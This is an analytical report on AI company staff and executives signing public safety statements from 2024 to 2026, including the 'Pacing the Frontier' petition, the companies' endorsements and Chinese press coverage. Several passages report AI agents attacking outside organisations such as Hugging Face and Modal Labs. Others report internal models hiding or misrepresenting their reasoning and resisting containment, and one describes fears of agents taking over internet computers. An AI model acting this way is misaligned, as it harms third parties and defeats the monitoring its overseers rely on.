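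The only AI company executives the newsletter could identify as signatories were Zhang Peng and Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Zhang's signature is unusual because, as a chief executive, he can change what his company builds. He had also signed the IDAIS declaration in Beijing in 2024, so he was not simply following other signatories. Andrew Yao also signed the superintelligence statement.

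Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud signed, so the signatures don't show that Chinese companies are more willing than American ones to accept a ban. Z.ai also had less to lose from a ban than OpenAI if, as seems likely, OpenAI was closer to building superintelligence in 2025, because a ban would hold back the leader while others caught up. Zhang may still be entirely sincere, and his earlier signature is some evidence that he is.

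### What signatories and their colleagues said

Gao gave his reasons in an online discussion in 2025. Bagiński and Buteau had urged company employees who privately favoured a ban on artificial general intelligence to say so publicly, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. Gao replied that he had done this loudly and often. He wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished "we could coordinate to not do that". He was asking for coordination, not for his employer, OpenAI, to stop alone, and he did not accuse it of anything its rivals were not also doing.

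Others in the discussion disagreed with him for reasons that had little to do with loyalty. One OpenAI employee was happy to speed up the company's work and opposed a general pause on AI, but would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence if someone could design it well. An Anthropic employee went further than Gao and thought a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the current course, but still considered working on Anthropic's models good on balance because it gave the company more influence. Both employees might have agreed with much of the statement, but an outsider who saw only that they had not signed would not know this.

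A Google DeepMind researcher gave the fullest explanation of why staff keep quiet. The researcher thought a ban had no realistic chance and that campaigning for one could reduce an employee's influence on safety inside the company. Employees of large companies need approval for interviews, and one who used an interview to attack the industry would probably not get approval again. The researcher thought a company might fire someone who repeatedly ignored its instructions about interviews, but doubted it would do so over a single remark. The researcher would also have been surprised if more than 50 people at the leading companies had spoken out for a ban; the institute counted 15.

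An advocate of a ban objected that this silence misleads governments. He said several elected officials had noticed that the companies warn of danger but never ask to be shut down along with their competitors. His account is second-hand and supports his own argument. If he is right, though, officials are already drawing conclusions from what company staff do not say, and some of those conclusions will be wrong.

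Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, agreed that fear was holding people back, telling a reporter at the launch that the beliefs were "already there" but people did not feel free to state them. The comments from OpenAI and Anthropic staff only partly support him. The Anthropic employee regularly expressed such views at work and faced few social consequences, but expected other companies to be less tolerant. Another participant, who opposed any ban, defended Gao's right to speak and wanted OpenAI and its competitors to have a culture that allowed it.

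The coverage of the two launches mentions no company that endorsed either text or publicly criticised an employee for signing. There is also no public sign of retaliation. Gao signed both texts and was still at OpenAI in July 2026, when he signed the pacing petition. Pachocki was still its chief scientist. This suggests that the risk of dismissal was low, at least for these two, but outsiders would not see lost promotions or cancelled interviews.

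### How far the texts conflict with company positions

The red-lines call is in tension with most of the companies' positions but does not directly conflict with any of them, because governments could still draw the lines where the companies would accept them. The superintelligence statement is much harder to reconcile with the companies' aims. Altman has described OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company", and Nolan also names Meta and Google DeepMind as actively pursuing superintelligence. The table below compares the two texts with the companies' requests to the US government in March 2025 and with these stated aims.

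| Company | Red-lines call | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tension: it wanted a voluntary federal scheme, while signatories wanted enforcement | Direct conflict: it aims to build what the signatories would ban |
| Google | Tension: it opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on model development | Direct conflict: a ban would be such a checkpoint, and DeepMind pursues superintelligence |
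| Anthropic | Tension: it wanted tighter chip controls on China, a necessary partner in any agreement | Tension: it wanted a wider American lead, but a lead does not require superintelligence |
| Meta | Compatible in general; some possible red lines would restrict open models | Direct conflict with its aim, though not with a specific request to government |

The red lines' effect on Meta would depend on where they were drawn. A rule about nuclear weapons would not affect the company, but another of the campaign's examples is a ban on systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. A company that lets anyone download its models cannot recall every copy, so this ban might stop Meta from releasing its most capable models that way.

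Anthropic's later conduct makes its employees' signatures on the red-lines call look closer to company policy. According to the campaign's website, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 it refused to drop those limits. The campaign gives both uses as examples of red lines. Because the refusal put a valuable contract at risk, it is better evidence than staff signatures that Anthropic would accept those two limits. It does not show whether Anthropic would accept a limit on its models' capabilities.

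The superintelligence statement and OpenAI's proposal to the government differ over who decides when the company's systems are safe enough to build. OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership that would leave this decision to the company. The signatories would give it to scientists and the public, and OpenAI would have to stop pursuing its stated goal until both agreed. Someone at OpenAI might object that the statement does not really conflict with the company's aims, since OpenAI also wants superintelligence to be safe, and on Russell's reading the two could be compatible.

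### Why fewer people signed than in 2023

Far fewer company employees signed these texts than the extinction statement, and they were less senior.

| Company | Extinction statement, October 2024 | Red-lines call, mid-2026 | Superintelligence statement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 18 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 108 | 33 | 15 |

The difference in how long the lists had been open does not explain the decline. The extinction statement had 58 signatories from these companies by the day after its launch, nearly four times as many as the superintelligence statement had after several weeks.

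Fewer staff signed the texts that posed a greater threat to their companies' plans, but that threat does not appear to have been decisive. Most of the decline, from 108 to 33, came with the red-lines call, which did not directly conflict with any company's position. If a threat to the company's purpose had been decisive, the red-lines call should have drawn nearly as many staff signatures as the extinction statement.

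The differences between companies also don't fully fit this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a third fewer signatories on the October text than on the red-lines call, but Anthropic's staff should have been less reluctant to sign than OpenAI's, because Nolan did not name Anthropic among the companies pursuing superintelligence. Google DeepMind's number fell by nearly three-quarters, as the explanation would predict, but the numbers are so small that a few friends deciding to sign together could change the pattern.

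How organisers sought signatures better explains the low numbers on the red-lines call. They invited people "of significant standing or achievement" and reviewed each submission, which may have put off junior engineers. They did not apply the rule strictly, since the published list includes school pupils and a parish priest. But they aimed their campaign at diplomats and public figures, and many company employees may never have received a request. The Center for AI Safety had verified signatures on the extinction statement by email or personal contact, and OpenAI's staff could see from Altman's name at the top that it was safe to add theirs.

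A letter from early 2026 supports this explanation. In it, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to keep limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both limits were among the campaign's example red lines, and the letter described them more specifically than the call, which had 38 signatories from the two companies. Staff were evidently willing to sign their names to red lines when the request concerned their own employer and a dispute in the news.

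Recruitment cannot explain who signed the superintelligence statement in the same way, because anyone could sign it online. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures around the end of October, and its count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. An OpenAI engineer might have hesitated to sign because of the organiser, since many people in the industry associated the Future of Life Institute with its unpopular pause letter. She might also have hesitated because of the other signatories. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the support of religious leaders and politicians from left and right, but a researcher might not want to be listed alongside Steve Bannon.

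The institute's reputation could explain a good part of the low total, but not why chief executives also avoided the red-lines call, which other groups organised. Politics may have influenced them more. In 2023, Altman told a receptive Congress that AI needed a licensing agency. By September 2025, the White House was dismissing existential risk as an ideology, and a chief executive who signed a call for global enforcement would have annoyed an administration from which he wanted chips, energy and federal pre-emption.

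The conflict with company aims is most convincing as an explanation of why the two statements drew signers of different rank. OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders signed the red-lines call, which they could do without disowning their company's goal. By November 2025, neither they nor any other leader of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement. An engineer can believe that governments should forbid the company's main project and still work there, as Gao did, but a chief scientist, whose job is to lead that project, would find this much harder to explain.

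But senior staff had not given up on public statements. In July 2026, with the same administration in power, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among those asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, in a statement that did not require anyone to stop building anything.

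## July to December 2026: a staff petition that the employers endorsed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the US government that two of their employers publicly backed. Google and OpenAI staff had written letters in similar numbers earlier that year, but to their own employers.

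### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control the systems. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development".

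The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, nor did they call for a law, a treaty or a ban. The text sets no deadline and does not mention China, though an international effort without China would achieve little. The US government could meet the whole request by funding research into ways to verify a slowdown, without ordering one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause".

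Some signatories would go much further than the petition. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Vie McCoy signed despite opposing any stop to AI development. Both could support the petition because it only calls for having the option.

The petition's request is also modest enough to be compatible with nearly everything the companies were lobbying for. A company can ask Congress to override state laws, or to keep advanced chips out of China, and still want the government to figure out how a slowdown might work.

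The signatories also presented their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The Trump administration had been restricting new models case by case for the previous two months. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi interpreted the phrase as an appeal to the White House, which could treat pacing as an extension of its existing policy.

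### Counting the signatories

Neither Nolan nor Axios named the organisers in their launch reports or explained how anyone had checked that signatories worked where they claimed to. The organisers evidently knew the identity of at least one signatory, an OpenAI employee who writes online as Roon. Roon signed with a real name, and the organisers decided to print the pseudonym. Colleagues could quickly expose an impostor among the named signatories, but outsiders have no way to verify the 267 anonymous entries.

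A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on launch day has 1,134 entries. The count reached 1,224 the next day and passed 1,300 by early September. Most of the signatories were listed on the first day, so the organisers had probably been collecting signatures inside the companies for some time. By contrast, nearly half of the extinction statement's signatories from the leading companies joined after its launch.

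Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. He searched the petition's website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. The table shows his figures beside the counts in the saved list.

| Company | Saved list | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Trask's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
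| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

A text search can count people twice. Leo Gao's employer, for example, appears beside both his signature and his comment. But this hardly affects the shares, which are almost the same in the saved list: 9.6% for Anthropic, 3.2% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google.

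The headcounts are a bigger problem, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some leave an old job listed or never create a profile. The Google estimate is the least reliable of the three. Its numerator includes people from Google Cloud and Google's hardware teams, but its denominator, 10,219, is far too low for all of Google and may be too high for DeepMind alone, which had roughly 2,600 employees in mid-2024. The true share of DeepMind's staff could therefore be well above or below 1.9%.

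All three estimates also give recruiters and research scientists equal weight. A foreign government that wants to know what the people who build the models think would need the share of researchers who signed, which can't be calculated from the list because many signatories gave no job title. That share is probably higher than the share among all staff. As thezvi observed, far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

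Anthropic supported the petition and its chief executive signed it, so its staff had little to fear from signing, yet about nine in ten did not. Most were presumably busy, indifferent to petitions or unaware of this one. The small number of employees who signed riskier statements, such as the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, is therefore poor evidence that everyone else disagreed.

### The executives

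Dario Amodei signed, as did four other Anthropic co-founders: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are not among the prominent names at the top of the list.

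Dean Ball's signature is perhaps the most surprising. In October 2025 he had criticised the superintelligence statement for the global authority it would require. By July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed the petition because he thought it would be "negligent" to have no plan for slowing down if that became necessary. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since the petition does not specify what authority would set the pace.

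### What the endorsements change

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition within a day. OpenAI was more cautious, saying it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition outright and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed.

Anthropic took this position nearly two months before its staff signed the petition in July. On 4 June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. In its research that month, the company also argued that the world lacked the tools for pacing, which is the petition's central point.

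OpenAI was also involved before publication. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July that the company had helped shape the petition's language, and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have endorsed the text only to avoid an open quarrel with its staff, and the wording is some evidence of what the company could accept that summer.

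The signatories were at odds with the US government, if with anyone. Michael Kratsios had twice rejected global governance of AI, and six weeks after the petition, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". The disagreement was between the companies and Washington, so a diplomat who took the petition for a staff revolt would have misread it.

Google's and Meta's positions are less clear. The launch reports mention no endorsement from either company, so the 253 signatories there signed without their employers' public support, but also without any sign of opposition. Google had proposed compulsory oversight of frontier developers the month before, and one of its researchers, Stephanie Chan, wrote beside her signature that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Meta's chief scientist signed, so it is unlikely that employees there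 were rebelling against the company, though that signature does not commit Meta to anything.

One reader of thezvi's newsletter doubted that the petition would work. The reader argued that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, but this one was trying to change a government policy that its signatories did not control. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that policymakers don't know which risks matter, so a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting. The employers' endorsements probably help, because an official can cite the companies as well as their employees.

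### Soares's objection to the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the signatories had understated the danger. He was glad the petition existed and approved of its frankness about automated research, but he found evasions in most of its clauses.

The petition's opening sentence says that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this opening to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin by praising the commute. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because the public might think of models that hack other companies, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that the "security measures" the signatories mentioned would help against a system that was rapidly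 improving itself. His version of the statement says that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

thezvi agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's version of that clause, but defended the final text. The word "stop" would have cost many signatures, and the ambiguity about the risks was deliberate, since it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. "Pace" was a good choice for the same reason.

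The numbers are consistent with this defence. Fifteen current employees of the leading companies had signed the superintelligence statement within weeks of its launch, compared with more than a thousand for the petition. But the petition also had the companies' approval and followed an alarming security incident, so its softer wording can't explain the whole difference.

Soares guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the text, and Altman's remark suggests that Soares was at least partly right. Each concession that made the petition easier to sign also made a signature less informative to outside observers, a problem that thezvi's defence does not address. By the end, Amodei, Carroll and McCoy could all sign the same sentence while wanting quite different things.

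### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon signed the petition as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

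Coxon and his chief executive had thus signed the same request, and the list of names didn't show that Coxon thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. His resignation is much better evidence of what he believed, because he may have given up a good deal of money by leaving. Anthropic was then preparing a stock-market listing that might value it at close to $2 trillion, though the amount he lost would depend on how many of his shares had vested.

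Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and had also signed the petition, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure that it does what people intend. But he did not accuse Anthropic of irresponsibility and, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, believed that it was "trying its best".

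Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he was right, the familiar picture of worried engineers and complacent bosses does not fit Anthropic, where staff instead disagree about whether a worried person should keep building AI.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised a similar doubt that week. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. Pachocki could reasonably reply that this is why he wanted rules for everyone, but it also shows that a warning from the chief scientist is a poor guide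 to what the company will do.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national rules at about the same time, so it could argue, as it had in the SB 1047 dispute, that Washington should regulate AI. That argument was no stronger than in 2024, because Congress had still not passed such a law.

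### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He linked to the petition's website but went well beyond the petition, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had come to this view because AI had started to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

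He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. He now thought that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for his company, which spent those three years catching up with OpenAI.

Amodei's plan had three parts:

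- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping their export controls on chips.

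Anthropic committed itself to the first part at once, without waiting for its rivals. Altman soon agreed to match it.

The third part contains two requests that are in tension. Amodei wanted China to accept limits on AI while the United States denied it the chips to compete. He saw the chip controls as part of the plan, because a secure American lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. The plan makes sense from an American perspective, but it would require China to help preserve that lead, and Chinese officials had used the 2024 talks in Geneva to press for the controls to be removed.

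### The November report on unreleased models

By late November some staff had gone further than either the petition or Amodei. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

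They worried most that the usual checks were failing. Researchers have often relied on models writing out their reasoning, so that people or other programs can check it for signs of cheating. The most advanced internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. In some tests, the researchers found the models difficult or impossible to contain.

In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic objected to keeping the strongest models for internal use, an idea popular with some insiders: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It had good reason to object, because its own agents had already attacked outside organisations during tests.

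Mills's report is the best public evidence of disagreement inside the companies after the petition, but it does not establish how many employees disagree. "Many" could mean thirty people or three thousand, and some of her sources were outside the companies. The employees are also anonymous, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the public to hear from them directly. Until they speak publicly, a foreign government cannot tell whether the sources work on the models in question.

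Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the leadership would put profits first. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior people worry most, though both could be true if executives accept that the danger is grave but expect to have more time. Some of the insiders wanted development to stop, which no company had offered. A week later, Amodei, their chief executive, again described stopping development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

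### The appeals of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both published new proposals on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, earlier than the usual pre-release check. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

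The most unusual proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei wanted to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. The agency would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching progress on safety, but Amodei did not propose values for them.

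He tied all this to tougher measures against China. He backed three chip export bills that legislators were trying to add to the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted to limit China's remote access to data centres.

Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay is real, it is evidence that Anthropic is sincere, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have published the essay and kept training. Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, and Amodei presented the delay as an experiment that the company could end. The embedded evaluators might be able to check, but thezvi reports in *On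 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Hours later, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

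OpenAI favoured setting the thresholds using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity results even though competitors could learn from them. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman conceding that this was "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot".

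The memo brings OpenAI closer to the superintelligence statement, which only four of its employees had signed a year earlier. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and Altman thought society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. These views match the statement's two conditions, safety and public consent. But the signatories wanted development to stop until both were met, while OpenAI thinks it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI and would stop only at a threshold. On that reading, OpenAI's position is still in tension with the statement but no longer directly conflicts with it.

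Brockman's name on the memo also makes it harder to infer OpenAI's position from his donations to Leading the Future. He may see no contradiction between the two, since the light rules the committee favours for most AI can coexist with strict rules for superintelligence.

Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but did not publish a plan.

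### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the makers of many small custom models could not afford them (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

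Amodei answers this directly by proposing a law that would cover only frontier companies, so a start-up that adapts a small model for hospitals would not need an embedded evaluator. VandeHei and Allen answer differently, saying that safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. These answers conflict because exempting small models would leave that danger in place, and Sacks is right about the cost if the law covers them.

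His charge is more convincing when applied to companies trying to reach the frontier. A new rival to Anthropic would have to pay for audits and wait out the 60 to 90 days while trying to catch up. Tighter chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei knew people would suspect him of this and had mentioned the accusation himself in September.

Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they complied with the federal rules. A company acting purely in its own interest would more likely ask for the opposite, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it sought relief from state rules and protection from liability. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, and would hurt it most when it had a new model well ahead of everyone else's.

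## How China and other governments have read the statements

Sacks thought Amodei's plan would shut out small American companies, while Chinese state newspapers thought it would shut out China. The newspapers were responding to an essay by a chief executive, and they were far more hostile than the technology websites and WeChat accounts that many Chinese readers use to follow American debates about AI.

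### American warnings in translation

Several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024) by Bit Wise, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise added that English-speaking readers seldom pay the same attention to Chinese debates. Altman, Bengio and Russell are famous, and Chinese outlets might not cover an unknown engineer's views as closely.

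*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping American dominance through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
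| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race to superintelligence between the US and China | More than 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

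Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. State outlets gave the essays little coverage, although The Paper, a state-owned news site, picked up two of them. Not all of the interest was in safety. Aschenbrenner's essay had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, when his hedge fund's returns made news.

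About 85% of the sources took no position on the essays. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay faithfully in January 2026 and called him "gentle and elegant". Many Chinese readers would not have known that Amodei also describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a grave threat in that essay. Only 18% of the sources on his essay mentioned competition between the US and China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

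The study's author doubts that the government ordered these cuts, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets discussed the passages about China. Editors more likely censored themselves or thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Someone who read an abridged version in January would have learned that Amodei fears powerful AI, but not that he fears China's government having it.

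Translations could also affect policy. AI Frontiers cites research by Matt Sheehan, who found that Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers digest international debates about AI and bring them into rulemaking. A petition by American engineers might reach Chinese regulators this way even if no official read the original. The study suggests that contributors to AI Era and to Synced, another large WeChat account, may influence policymakers, but gives no example of a rule they helped shape. If they do, officials would be relying on what the translators chose to pass on.

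### The pacing petition in the Chinese-language press

Chinese outlets reported the pacing petition the morning after its launch. Nearly all of them mentioned employees or "practitioners" in their headlines, so readers who saw only the headlines would not have thought the companies had signed it.

The exception was Fortune China, which published a translation of Nolan's English report a week later. The English headline began with "More than 1,200 AI workers". In the headline of the Chinese version, Nolan's *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* (2026), the workers became "leading figures" of the AI industry. The Chinese text still mentions employees, but it describes all the signatories as heavyweights, whereas Nolan had written only that prominent people were among them. The translator also changed the "government-backed guidance" that Nolan said the companies wanted to regulatory rules. Together, these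 small changes make a staff petition read more like a request for regulation from the industry's leaders. The translator kept a passage on the fear that a Western pause would help China, so not every translation makes the cuts that AI Frontiers found.

Readers could also get quite different ideas of the companies' attitude. At 8:01 on 29 July, the finance desk of Phoenix's news site, ifeng, published *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), which reported, based on Bloomberg, that OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. Eight minutes later, the site's technology desk published *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), which drew on Business Insider and quoted supportive posts by both companies. Someone who read only the first article could reasonably have seen the petition as dissent.

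The technology desk also quoted Altman as saying he wanted to pace AI in a way that nobody could mistake for regulatory capture or collusion between the leading companies. The Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao distinguished more clearly between the chief executive and the staff. Sing Tao Headline's *OpenAI等科企逾千员工联署 促美政府控制AI发展速度* (2026) reported that Altman had not signed, though he too thought that developers might have to slow down.

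*超千名AI从业者联名请求* (2026), a report by the financial outlet Yicai carried on Sina, described the signatories as researchers and practitioners from more than ten companies. *全球超千名AI从业者联名请求美国支持AI安全国际合作，呼吁建立"刹车"机制* (Zhong 钟, 2026), on the technology site IT168, reported that supporters saw the petition as an important step in practitioners' bottom-up push for safety. But Zhong also credited the signatories with proposals that are not in the petition, including a cross-border warning system and shared safety tests. A Chinese official who relied on this article would think that more than a thousand American employees had agreed on the outline of a treaty.

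### Huxiu's account of the petition

The fullest Chinese account is *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), which the business site Huxiu republished from a WeChat account. It begins with OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements and presents staff and employers as allies. The writer was struck that Amodei had personally asked the government to regulate his own company.

Huxiu also explained how the organisers had checked identities, which most American readers did not learn. All signatories, including the anonymous ones, had to use a company email address or send proof of employment, such as a photograph of a staff badge. According to The Decoder, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the petition. Outsiders who trust the anonymous entries are relying on the organisers to have done these checks properly.

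The writer estimated that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed, while Trask's estimate was just under one in ten. Huxiu's headline also placed all 1,100 or more signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic, though about a quarter worked elsewhere. Both mistakes make the two companies' staff look more united than they were.

The writer used Meta as a clear case of an employee at odds with an employer. On the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in the Wall Street Journal saying he was puzzled that so many people who build AI predict doom. He thought it was dangerous to believe that AI is safe only if very few people control it. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had hired from OpenAI at great expense, had just signed the petition. The writer concluded that Zuckerberg and Zhao were each speaking for themselves.

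This is the closest any of the Chinese outlets came to treating a signatory as a dissenter, and it makes it harder to read the signatures from Meta as the company's opinion. But Zhao and Zuckerberg may disagree less than the writer suggests. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Zhao asked for AI development "driven by responsibility and thoughtfulness", which Zuckerberg could accept without changing his essay.

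Four days before its endorsement, OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in a letter that defended open models and opposed restricting them too early. In its response to the petition, OpenAI offered to work with the open-source community on pacing, which the writer saw as an attempt to bring supporters of pacing and supporters of open models together. The two positions are in tension because nobody can recall open models if governments later agree on limits.

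The writer also passed on doubts from American critics. A think-tank scholar found it intolerable that the companies wanted the government to impose limits on everyone. A commenter on Hacker News, an American discussion site, asked whether the companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose, now that China's Kimi K3 and other open models had caught up. Huxiu's readers had therefore met the suspicion, that a slowdown would protect American companies from Chinese competitors, seven weeks before state newspapers took it up.

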